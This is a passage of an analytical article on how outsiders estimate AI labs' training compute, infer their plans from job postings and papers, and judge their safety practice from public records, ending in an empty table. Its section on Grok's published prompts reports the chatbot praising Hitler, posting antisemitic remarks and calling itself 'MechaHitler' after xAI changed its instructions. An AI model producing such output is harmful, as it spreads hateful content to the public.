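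DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to do both calculations. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using the total of 671 billion parameters instead would give a figure 18 times too high. DeepSeek also reported about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same BF16 and FP8 speeds but slower connections between chips. At full BF16 speed, those hours would allow about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, so the two results agree if utilisation was 33%.

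That figure is plausible, but DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8, and utilisation was only about 16% of the chip's peak FP8 speed. Both percentages describe the same run, so anyone who uses one to estimate another model's compute has to combine it with the peak speed for the same number format.

The comparison also limits how wrong the reported hours could be. Even at full FP8 speed, V3 would have needed about 460,000 chip-hours, so a claim of 280,000 could not have been true. But all the inputs came from DeepSeek, and the comparison wouldn't reveal an error that changed the tokens and the hours in the same proportion.

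The two formulas are harder to reconcile for gpt-oss-120b. At 35% utilisation of the BF16 speed, its 2.1 million H100-hours come to about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train 5.1 billion active parameters on about 85 trillion tokens. OpenAI described the text only as "trillions of tokens". It may have used that many tokens, but it seems more likely that utilisation was far below 35% or that many of the hours went to reinforcement learning. An estimate from the hours alone would probably have been too high, while one based on a guess at the token count could easily have missed most of the compute.

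### How often developers name their chips

The hardware formula needs at least the type of chip. In June 2026, Hugging Face researchers published an audit of how often developers disclose it, *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds et al., 2026). They examined roughly the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the site as of early May and found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of them. They found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of the 3,876 models in their final count, or 41%.

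They used a program to search up to three documents for each model (the model card, the linked paper and the GitHub repository) for terms associated with each chip maker. Some terms count as strong evidence and can end the search immediately. When the program finds weaker evidence, such as the name of a particular chip, it queries a language model, which must give a definite answer.

One of the strong signals for Nvidia is "CUDA", the name of the company's software for running programs on its chips. The word appears in training scripts, but also in the usage examples on many model cards, where a line of code moves the finished model onto the user's Nvidia chip. A developer could train a model on Google's TPU chips and still include such a line. Because a strong signal can end the search, the program might then record Nvidia without checking a paper that names the TPUs.

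Several signals for other companies have the same weakness. OpenVINO (Intel), Core ML (Apple) and SNPE (Qualcomm) are mainly tools for running finished models, and Amazon designed its Inferentia chips for that purpose. The figure of 1,581 is therefore best read as a count of models with some sign of Nvidia hardware or software. It may well be close to the number trained on Nvidia chips, given how common they are, but the audit can't establish that. Ríos and colleagues don't report an error rate for the program, but they published its code, its prompts and the resulting dataset, so others could measure one by checking a sample by hand.

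The share with no signal is also imprecise. The program doesn't track Cerebras, which trained its Cerebras-GPT models on its own chips, so it could miss a disclosure that a human reader would find at once. Ríos and colleagues note that some facts about training on Huawei's Ascend chips appear only in Chinese-language announcements. Among the notable labs, they found documentation of training on Ascend only for Zhipu (now Z.ai), although the press has widely reported that DeepSeek trains on Ascend chips too.

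Closed models are no better documented. According to Ríos and colleagues, Epoch AI's database of notable models lists the training hardware for only 38% of closed ones. Public sources link both OpenAI and Anthropic to chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but neither company discloses which chips it used for which model. Knowing the chip reveals only its peak speed, so an estimate still needs the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilisation from other sources.

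### Buildings, spending and benchmark scores

Epoch AI's dataset had compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023, and some of those figures are estimates. When a lab publishes neither its token count nor its chip-hours, researchers look for physical or financial evidence of how large the training run could have been.

Data centres are hard to hide, and their power supply limits how many chips they can hold, so outsiders can estimate how much compute a lab had available for training. In *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, estimates that one building at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, with about 50 megawatts for computing equipment, holds 32,000 H100s. Running them for three months at 40% of their FP8 speed would give about 2 × 10²⁶ operations for a 2024 model. Street-level photographs can help with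 the dates. Google Street View images from September 2024 show walls on only three of the site's buildings, so a fourth could not have contributed to any model trained by then. This method estimates only what a lab could have done, since the lab may have used half the chips or trained for six weeks.

Epoch AI uses similar arithmetic for the industry as a whole. To project the largest training run of a future year, it multiplies the money invested in the hardware by the speed each dollar buys and by the length of the run. In May 2025 it estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released that February, was the first model in its dataset to exceed 10²⁶ operations. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, or about 10 if investment stalled and about 80 if it boomed. Each scenario has an 80% confidence interval, which reflects uncertainty about hardware prices, the length of runs and how compute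 is spread over models. These ranges apply to the number of models and don't show how far off the estimate for any single model, such as Grok-3, might be.

A lab's total spending is an even less reliable guide to the compute used in a single run. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% of peak BF16 speed. At $2 an hour, a typical rental price a couple of years earlier, that would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent in the quarter. Much of the rest pays for serving customers and for research. Josh You told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that the big companies use a lot of their compute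 for experiments to find the best training recipes. An estimate that assumed training compute grew in step with the budget could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Epoch AI has also estimated compute from benchmark scores by plotting the compute of models whose makers disclosed it against their scores, then finding the amount that corresponds to a closed model's score. The plot has gaps if the models took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing models and tests on a single numerical scale, so that one can compare models that never took the same test. The method assumes no particular relation between capability and compute, so others can use the scale to measure that relation from the data.

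The relation between benchmark scores and training compute changes quickly. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a curve fitted to last year's models assigns 3 × 10²⁶ operations to some score, a lab with this year's methods might reach the same score with 5 × 10²⁵. A benchmark estimate will therefore tend to be too high for new models, especially those from the most efficient labs.

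Labs can also raise scores without a larger pretraining run. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) relays Anthropic's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the company's capability index. Estimating pretraining compute from a curve fitted to such scores would have implied a much larger run for 3.7 Sonnet. The same method could also underestimate compute. Transformer notes that Grok 4, which xAI had pretrained on more data than any other model at the time, did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

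The scores depend on the test set-up. Ríos and colleagues cite a comparison by Epoch AI of different companies that serve the same model, GLM-4.6. Its score on GPQA Diamond was about 85% with the best of them and close to zero with the worst. Most of that range presumably comes from broken set-ups, which a careful tester would notice. A loss of a few points would be much harder to spot, and on a steep curve it could noticeably change the compute estimate.

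### From price to size to compute: Claude Opus 4.x

A price is a weak clue to a model's size, since a larger model usually costs more to run. To get from size to training compute, let *r* be the number of training tokens per active parameter. Then *D* = *rN*, and the first formula becomes

*C* ≈ 6*rN*²

Because *N* is squared, a twofold error in the guessed model size produces a fourfold error in the compute estimate.

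Nesov applied this reasoning to Claude Opus 4.x, a series of Anthropic models whose size and training compute the company has not published. He based his estimate on hardware and used the price as a check. In late 2024, Anthropic announced that a coming cluster of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips would deliver more than five times the computing power used to train its current models. Outsiders estimated that the cluster would have about 400,000 chips, roughly as fast as 250,000 H100s, so the older models were trained on the equivalent of at most 50,000 H100s. Running 50,000 H100s for three months at 40% of their peak FP8 speed gives about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

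He based his assumption of FP8 training on Nvidia's next chips, the Rubin generation. FP8 was twice as fast as BF16 in earlier generations but is 4.4 times as fast in Rubin, which he took as a sign that labs wanted to train in FP8. This is reasonable evidence about where large labs were heading, but weaker evidence about a model that Anthropic trained in 2024 on older hardware.

Nesov based *r* on published experiments that looked for the most efficient ratio of training tokens to parameters for a given amount of compute. *Slowdown After 2028*, an earlier LessWrong post, gives the two main results. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that about 20 tokens per parameter worked best at 6 × 10²³ operations, and Meta's report on Llama 3 found about 40 at 4 × 10²⁵. Neither figure is for a mixture-of-experts model. Nesov took from a 2025 paper that the best ratio is three times as high for such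 a model when it has eight times as many total as active parameters, and so tripled the Llama 3 figure to 120. Solving the formula for *N* then gives about 650 billion active parameters, trained on 78 trillion tokens.

The price check starts with the cost of reading a million input tokens. A model with 650 billion active parameters needs 2 × (650 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ operations to do this, or 1.3 × 10¹⁸, which takes a Trainium 2 chip about 28 minutes at 60% of its FP8 speed. Nesov put the chip's cost at $1.23 an hour, so the million tokens cost about $0.57, while Anthropic charged $5. After also allowing for output tokens and discounts on repeated text, he estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on Opus 4.8 was 83–84%. This looked consistent with an earlier claim by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that the margin was over 80%.

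SemiAnalysis's claim would also fit a much smaller model. Nesov calculated that with 400 billion active parameters the margin would be 87–89%. Cutting the size by more than a third changes the margin by only about four percentage points, which is less than the uncertainty in outsiders' knowledge of Anthropic's costs.

Changes in price are ambiguous as well. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Opus 4.0 and 4.1 but $5 from Opus 4.5 on, and the newer model was also faster. Opus 4.5 could reasonably be a much smaller model, but Nesov thought Anthropic might have kept the same pretrained model and moved it to new Trainium 2 servers, which had been scarce when Opus 4.0 came out. Anthropic also changed the tokenizer between Opus 4.6 and 4.7. This is evidence that the whole series did not come from the same pretrained model, but it is not conclusive, because Zhang and Goldstein's experiment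 with Qwen had shown that one can replace a model's vocabulary and keep the rest of its weights.

### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a rare first-hand figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that many took "considerably less" and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same point on X. Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (backslashN, 2026).

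The statement does not name the models. "Most" could include several small ones, such as Haiku 5.5, but the remark about the frontier means that small models were not the only ones below the line. Some of the largest could still have exceeded it. Nesov, replying to backslashN, suggested that Mythos and Fable were above 10²⁶, and probably Opus 5.5 too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below.

If he is right about Opus 4.x, his earlier estimate was at least three times too high. He revised it in the same reply.

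| Assumption | Original | Revised | Effect on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (*N*) | 650 billion | 450 billion | ÷ 2.1 |
| Tokens per parameter (*r*) | 120 | 60 | ÷ 2 |
| 6*rN*² | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.73 × 10²⁶ | ÷ 4.2 |
| H100s or equivalent | 50,000 | 25,000 | ÷ 2 |
| Number format in training | FP8 | BF16 | ÷ 2 |
| Chips × time × speed × utilisation | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.79 × 10²⁶ | ÷ 4 |

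Both hardware totals assume 40% utilisation over three months. No single change would have brought either estimate below 10²⁶. With 450 billion parameters and the old ratio of 120, the result would still be about 1.5 × 10²⁶, as it would with the old size and a ratio of 60. Halving only the number of chips or only their speed would also leave the hardware total above 10²⁶.

Nesov also lowered the utilisation he assumed when Anthropic runs the model for customers, from 60–70% to about 40%. Otherwise the smaller model would have been cheaper to run, and Anthropic's margin at the same price would have been higher than in his original estimate. On the same Trainium 2 chips, a model with 450 billion parameters at 40% utilisation costs about $0.59 per million input tokens, compared with $0.57 in the original estimate. The price alone therefore doesn't show whether a lab is running a large model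 efficiently or a smaller one less efficiently.

Nesov chose the new values after reading Anthropic's statement, so the revised figure does not independently support it. He cited no new measurement of Opus's size or training text. Other combinations of values would also fit the statement, and labs don't always choose the ratio that makes the best use of training compute. DeepSeek trained V3 on 400 tokens per active parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. If Anthropic had done the same with 450 billion parameters, the training compute would have been about 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* describes how the Chinchilla result had earlier led labs to train smaller models on more data.

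Nesov's other estimates fell by about the same factor. He had estimated 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest model of 2026, which he said was probably Mythos 5, and in the reply he used 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. His estimate for Anthropic's next, larger model fell from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷. All of these estimates relied on the same assumptions about chips and number format, so one mistake affected them all. Even when several published estimates agree, they are weak evidence if they share an input that nobody outside the lab has checked.

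Anthropic's statement is what one would expect if estimates based on benchmarks and spending overlook gains in efficiency, and Kaplan gives this explanation himself. 机器之心 reports his view that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. He still considers compute important because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. A figure for one run can leave out the compute used for the experiments behind it, and possibly for generating synthetic data.

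Nobody outside Anthropic can verify its claim that most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and Anthropic has an interest in the claim. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish used it to argue for a lower legal threshold for training compute, which Anthropic has proposed since June. That doesn't obviously give Anthropic a reason to misstate the figure, though. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, and he acknowledged that the disclosure hurts it competitively. The claim, though limited, is probably accurate. It also suggests that fewer models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOPs than the 30 Epoch AI had projected for the start of 2027, although other labs may need more compute for the same result.

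The compute ceiling also implies a limit on a model's size. A model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations has at most about 530 billion active parameters if it was trained on 60 tokens per parameter, and at most about 200 billion at V3's ratio of 400. An outsider could apply either limit to a particular Claude model only if they knew it was one of the models Kaplan meant.

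## Job postings and research papers as evidence of a lab's plans

Outsiders often use a lab's job postings and research papers to infer what it plans to do next, whereas model files, token counts and chip-hours are evidence about models it has already built. Both postings and papers contain details that a press release would leave out, because a lab has to tell applicants roughly what they would work on and its researchers want credit for their ideas.

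### How outsiders count job postings

Labs list their openings on public web pages, so an analyst can copy the listings with a program, sort them into categories such as sales, research and hardware, and calculate each category's share. For *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, Lindsay gave much of this work to Claude Code and then questioned its findings. Companies usually remove a listing once they fill or cancel the job, so measuring change over time requires saved copies of earlier listings.

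Some entries on jobs pages are not vacancies. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Join our team* page marked its entry for researchers on honesty as an "Expression of Interest" and listed several versions of one fellowship programme separately. The number of hires per vacancy also varies. In a study for Epoch AI, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) warn that a single listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none.

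Careers pages also over-represent jobs that take a long time to fill. The number of open listings is roughly the number posted per month multiplied by the months each stays open. Suppose a lab posts 10 research jobs and 10 sales jobs every month, and fills the research jobs in one month and the sales jobs in three. Its page will show 10 research jobs and 30 sales jobs, so sales will make up 75% of the openings but only half of the hires.

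### Epoch AI's count of March 2026

Denain and Hutcheson collected the openings at several leading labs in early March 2026. Their figures for Anthropic and OpenAI, with those for a year earlier in brackets, were:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles | 31% (17%) | 28% (18%) |
| Technical roles helping customers adopt AI (part of the above) | 11% (5%) | 17% (11%) |
| Research | 12% | 7% |
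| Sales roles located in the US | 52% | 55% |
| Sales roles located in Europe | 29% | 21% |
| Sales roles located in Asia-Pacific | 19% | 24% |
| Roles for designing its own chips | 0 | 21 |

OpenAI's 21 chip roles were 3% of its openings, so it had roughly 700 openings in total. About 50 of those were in research. OpenAI also had 15 roles for a consumer device and seven for robotics. Google DeepMind had nine for robotics and two for glasses that display digital images. xAI advertised 27 roles in human data, the work of labelling and writing training examples. The other three labs had no roles dedicated to this work.

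Some of the study's interpretations follow closely from these counts. The share of Anthropic's job postings that were in sales nearly doubled, which is hard to explain unless the company was putting much more effort into selling. Other interpretations need more assumptions. Denain and Hutcheson take the growth in adoption roles as a sign that customers are struggling to make full use of the products. That may be true, but a company would also hire such people if they were its best way of winning large contracts. Denain and Hutcheson also infer from the overseas sales jobs that the labs do not expect national competitors to crowd them out of Europe and Asia, but a lab that did fear this might hire salespeople there even sooner.

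The xAI figure suggests that the company prefers to keep labelling in-house. The other labs may use just as much human labelling, since Denain and Hutcheson note that they tend to outsource it or hire less visibly.

For the consumer device, the text of the listings was more useful than their number. One was for an engineer to build imaging systems for a battery-powered portable device, another was for a researcher to run AI models on the device itself, and a third mentioned custom silicon (a chip designed for the purpose). From these, Denain and Hutcheson inferred that the device would be portable, with a camera and its own AI chip. They took two hardware and operations jobs in Singapore as a sign that OpenAI was moving towards manufacturing.

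### Devices, robots and chips since March

Later press reports mentioned both the camera and the battery. In July, *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the product was a smart speaker with a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own. In August, TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) added the shape and the price. The listings, as Denain and Hutcheson describe them, did not point to a speaker or to moving parts.

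The camera was also already public by March. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) had relayed it from The Information on 20 February, about two weeks before Epoch collected its data. The same report mentioned a smart lamp and possibly glasses, so the 15 roles may not all have been for one product.

The custom chip and the locally run models are harder to check because OpenAI did not plan to sell the device before 2027 (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit*). Apple had accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. In October, Mendes (2026, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*) reported that OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed material while the case continued, which no one could have predicted from job listings.

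OpenAI's robotics job listings correctly indicated that the company was serious about robotics, but they were a poor guide to the scale of its work. In January, TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) had reported a laboratory with about 100 people collecting data. Someone who saw only seven openings would probably have imagined a much smaller group. Denain and Hutcheson noticed that the jobs involved training robots in simulation. This fits Sam Altman's later statement, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*, that the team grew out of the company's research on simulating the world.

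Altman said the robots would first help specialists build infrastructure, with personal robots as a long-term aim. The study had not inferred this, and the soft parts or coverings mentioned in the listings could just as easily have suggested a household robot. The study had also interpreted the listings as a sign that production was scaling up. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's listing for a *Prototyping Lab Technician, Robotics*, still open in September, which describes a team exploring "a broad range of robotic form factors".

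OpenAI's listings for chip roles were good evidence of an existing programme rather than an early sign of a new one. In June the company presented Jalapeño, a chip it had developed with Broadcom to run finished models. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) reports that the design took nine months, so the two companies had probably done most of that work by the time Epoch counted the openings.

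Anthropic is the clearest case of job postings failing to predict a lab's plans. Denain and Hutcheson found no chip roles there and described the company as not developing its own chips. On 10 April, about five weeks after they collected their data, Reuters' *Anthropic weighs building its own AI chips, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering designing its own. One source said the company did not yet have a dedicated team, so the lack of chip roles probably reflected Anthropic's situation in March accurately, but it was a bad forecast. On 5 August, Anthropic confirmed that it was building a chip team, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*.

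The order of events helps explain the failure. The press reported the idea first, citing people who knew about the plans. Anthropic then hired Clive Chan, who had helped build OpenAI's chip programme, and The Next Web counts that hire among the signals that preceded the confirmation. A company starting a new kind of work often recruits its first few people privately and may not advertise until it has someone to lead them. A lack of job openings is therefore weak evidence about plans, especially for a project that a few people could start.

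Anthropic's chip listing also shows that counting each advertisement as one role can badly underestimate hiring. The single advertisement sought candidates in eight specialities, from physical design to packaging (Anthropic, 2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the team had 15 people by November.

The wording was more informative. New staff would write specifications, set up design procedures "from scratch" and decide what to build, buy or license. An outsider could infer that the project was at an early stage and that Anthropic would leave some of the work to partners. A second listing, which SiliconANGLE describes, concerned simulations in which Claude would learn to test chip designs. That listing also fits a later report, The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*,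 which said in November that the company was using its models to design the chips.

### How the choice of categories changes the picture

*What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), a website that tracks hiring, counted 3,156 openings at 25 companies in May 2026 and sorted them into 14 categories. It puts sales roles at 29% of OpenAI's openings, and its counts for Anthropic (130 of about 430) work out to 30%. Both shares are within a percentage point or so of Epoch's. Since the two groups counted separately, they are probably measuring something real.

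The website counted 60 "Hardware/Silicon" roles at OpenAI, a category that combines chips with other hardware, and concluded that the company was building its own chips to depend less on Nvidia. Two months earlier, Epoch had counted 21 chip roles, or 43 including device and robotics roles. New openings may account for the remaining difference. OpenAI was designing a chip, but anyone who took all 60 roles as evidence of that would have greatly overestimated the effort.

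The figures for xAI differ for a similar reason. The website lists 29% of the jobs, about 72, as data roles, while Epoch lists 27 for human labelling. The website's category presumably covers more kinds of data work.

Grouping categories can also build an interpretation into the numbers. For Anthropic, the website adds 48 roles in trust and safety, 25 in legal work and 18 in safety and alignment, calls the total of 91 a "compliance cluster", and attributes it to the requirements of selling to large companies and governments. But a count of openings doesn't show why a company wants the staff, and grouping the same 18 safety and alignment roles with research would support the opposite interpretation.

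Lindsay's earlier count gives a sales share of about 40% at both labs. It is undated, but its references to 2025 suggest it is from around the start of 2026. Epoch's own comparison shows the labs' interest in selling rising strongly over the year, but plotting Lindsay's figures with Epoch's would make it appear to collapse within a few months. The two counts use different definitions, and Lindsay found only 708 openings at three labs, about as many as Epoch's figures imply for OpenAI alone, so Lindsay's count may be incomplete.

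Lindsay also reports that OpenAI had 12.5 times as many openings as Anthropic for forward deployed engineers, who work inside customers' companies. The ratio comes from 25 roles against two, so one more listing at Anthropic would have cut it to about eight. Epoch's broader category of adoption roles, which also includes jobs such as "solutions architect", makes up 17% of OpenAI's openings and 11% of Anthropic's. Much of the apparent difference in strategy may therefore come from the two companies using different titles for similar jobs.

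Lindsay found roles in the hardware and silicon category only at DeepMind, yet predicted that OpenAI would reveal a consumer device because it was hiring camera and connectivity engineers. Those listings must have gone into another category. Lindsay based the prediction on reading the listings, and it was much better than the chart.

Even a count of zero depends on how the category is defined. In March, Anthropic advertised a job that involved turning "raw silicon" into something its models could run on. A simple keyword search would have counted this as chip design, but the silicon came from other companies, so Denain and Hutcheson were right to exclude such work.

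A small number of research openings is ambiguous. Lindsay counted seven at OpenAI and offered three explanations: the teams were full, the company was recruiting privately, or its research phase was over. Lindsay preferred the last, citing 31 openings in product engineering. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 in June and GPT-6 Astra in September, which makes the other two explanations more likely.

### What titles, authors and silences suggest

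Papers are evidence of what a lab's researchers were working on some months before publication. A title usually gives the problem and often the method. The author list shows who worked together, and readers often take a senior figure's name as a sign that the lab considers the work important. Neither the title nor the author list shows whether the lab will use the method in a product.

When a lab stops publishing on a subject, the work may have become too valuable to share, or it may have ended. OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2020, so anyone who inferred from its few robotics publications in 2023 that the work had stopped would have been right. The same inference would have been wrong in the summer of 2025, because the new laboratory that TMTPost described had opened that February. Job listings were the better clue in this case. In September 2025, *OpenAI Appears to Be Entering Its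 Robotics Era* (Urwin, 2025) was already citing the company's recruitment for humanoid robots.

### mHC, Engram and DeepSeek's next models

In January, TechNode relayed speculation that V4 would use both mHC and Engram. The speculation drew on two papers that DeepSeek had published within a few weeks of each other, *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) and *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), which presented Engram.

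The mHC paper concerns the connections between layers. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its result to a single running stream of numbers. An earlier design, hyper-connections, widens this into several parallel streams and lets the model learn how to mix them:

*X*′ = *BX* + *C* · *F*(*AX*)

Here *X* holds the streams, *A* combines them into one input for the layer *F*, *C* distributes the layer's output among them, and *B* mixes the old streams with one another. If *B* amplifies the signal by even 10% at every layer, the signal grows more than 300-fold over 61 layers, the depth of the larger V4 model. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that training with the earlier design often became numerically unstable. The mHC method requires every entry of *B* to be zero or positive and every row and column to add up to one. *B* can then only average the streams, so stacking many layers can't make the signal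 explode.

Engram uses short runs of tokens to look up rows in a very large table. This lets the model store a lot of information with little extra arithmetic, since it reads only a few rows at each step.

V4, released in April, used mHC but not Engram, although some readers had predicted in January that it would use both. Raschka dates the mHC paper to 31 December 2025, 114 days before V4's release. The V4 report listed "more sparse embedding modules" among the directions DeepSeek would explore, and cited the Engram paper as its example. In September, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) described Engram as a core component of V4.1, with tables of 189 GiB that feed two of the model's layers.

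The author lists would not have helped anyone guess the order. Both end with Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, and at least three other names seem to appear on both. If anything, the size of the experiments suggested the wrong order. Xie and colleagues tested mHC on models of up to 27 billion parameters, while the largest Engram model had 39.5 billion.

The Engram paper's experiments gave a better clue. The test models already used mHC, with four parallel streams, as an ordinary part of the design, so DeepSeek's researchers were treating mHC as settled while still measuring what Engram added. A careful reader in January could have concluded that mHC was more likely than Engram to be in the next model. V4 also has four streams, but this is only one case, and the clue is easier to see in hindsight.

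Neither paper described V4's compressed attention or its use of Muon. Other researchers had published the work on Muon in 2024 and 2025. An older DeepSeek paper on Native Sparse Attention, from February 2025, was the more useful guide to V4's attention because it had also combined compressed entries with selected and recent tokens. Readers who concentrated on the newest papers were likely to miss both.

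### Whether labs publish only what they can spare

Papers are arguably a misleading guide to a lab's plans because a lab will publish only what it can share without much loss. If so, a paper may even be a sign that the lab has dropped the idea or found something better, and outsiders never read about the methods the lab depends on.

DeepSeek's record in this case does not support the stronger version of the argument, since both techniques appeared in its models within about eight months. But DeepSeek releases its weights, so competitors can study a new architecture as soon as the model is out, and DeepSeek gives up only a short lead by publishing a few months earlier. A company with closed models may lose much more, because a paper can reveal something competitors would otherwise have to discover themselves. Such companies have a stronger reason to hold back their best methods, and some restrict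 what their researchers may publish.

The argument is therefore most plausible for the labs where outsiders have the most trouble testing it. Outsiders needed only the released model and its report to check whether V4 used a published technique. They can seldom make that check on a closed model, so a paper from its maker is better evidence of what the lab has tried than of what it uses.

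## What public records show about safety practice, and what inspection from inside found

Safety practice leaves fewer public traces than a lab's models or research plans, because no software depends on it. If a lab skips a safety test, the model still loads and answers the same way. A safety procedure consists mostly of decisions and checks, such as reading test results, judging them good enough and approving a release. These may leave an email or an internal log entry, but nobody outside the lab needs those records to use the product.

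Claims about safety are also hard to test because they are seldom precise. As Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or refute. The guess that MODEL1 stored 576 bytes per token was specific enough to be shown right or wrong, but a company could truthfully say it monitors how its staff use its models whether it reviews every session or samples a few.

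### Grok's published prompts

xAI has published the system prompts for its chatbot Grok in a GitHub repository since May 2025. That month, Grok had brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish its prompts so that the public could review changes.

On 6 July, xAI added two instructions to the prompt for the Grok account that answers posts on X. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. The other told it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July the account praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the account that afternoon and deleted the second instruction from the repository the same day.

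On 12 July, xAI said the posts were caused by an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which brought back a set of old instructions that stayed active for 16 hours. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The update was to other code, so the prompt repository had no record of it. Someone who had only the commits would probably conclude that the instruction recorded there caused the posts.

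Neither explanation fits all the facts. Willison found the "politically incorrect" instruction in the prompt for Grok 4, which xAI launched on 9 July, but that version produced no comparable outbreak. This suggests that the instruction alone was not enough to cause one, although Grok 4 was a different model in a different product. But on 6 July, a day before the update that xAI blamed, reporters had already quoted Grok's remarks about Jewish executives in Hollywood.

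The commits also don't show who approved the new instructions, whether anyone tested them first, or why the old ones were still in the system. Those facts matter most for judging xAI's safety practice. Unlike a config file, the public copy of Grok's prompt can be incomplete or out of date without breaking anything. The repository is a deliberate disclosure rather than a by-product of engineering work, so it deserves about as much trust as xAI's other statements. Its main advantage is that xAI can't quietly revise what it has already published, because anyone can keep a copy of the history.

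### Edits to policy pages

Companies often change their policy pages without publishing a history of the edits. Outsiders work out what changed, and between which dates, by comparing dated copies of a page that they saved themselves or got from the Internet Archive. The Midas Project, a US watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' policy pages.

In early 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic's transparency pages no longer listed the voluntary commitments the company had made to the Biden administration in 2023, including promises to share information about managing AI risks and to do research on bias. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. The group was right about the edit, but by Anthropic's account the removal did not mean it had withdrawn the commitments. Text may also disappear from a page because the company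 has moved it to another, and searching the rest of the site can help rule that out.

Anthropic made a more consequential edit to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. In version 3, from February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Both critics and defenders of the edit agree that it happened. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included it in a list of criticisms, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. Comparing the versions gives good evidence of what Anthropic no longer promises, but weaker evidence of how the company would behave, because nobody knows whether it would have kept the old promise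 when stopping was expensive.

Small changes in wording can matter too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the policy. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches the research threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and if AI plausibly explains the acceleration. The words "or expects" mean Anthropic can reach the threshold before it measures a doubling. Someone who compared only the number in two versions of the policy could easily miss this.

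### OpenAI's mission and other legal filings

A company can't quietly change a document it has filed with a government, as it can a web page. Most US non-profits must file a public yearly tax return, Form 990, in which they describe their mission. In February 2026 Willison collected the mission statements from OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 and arranged them as successive versions of one file, so readers could see the edits as they would in code.

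| Tax year | Change in OpenAI's mission statement |
|---|---|
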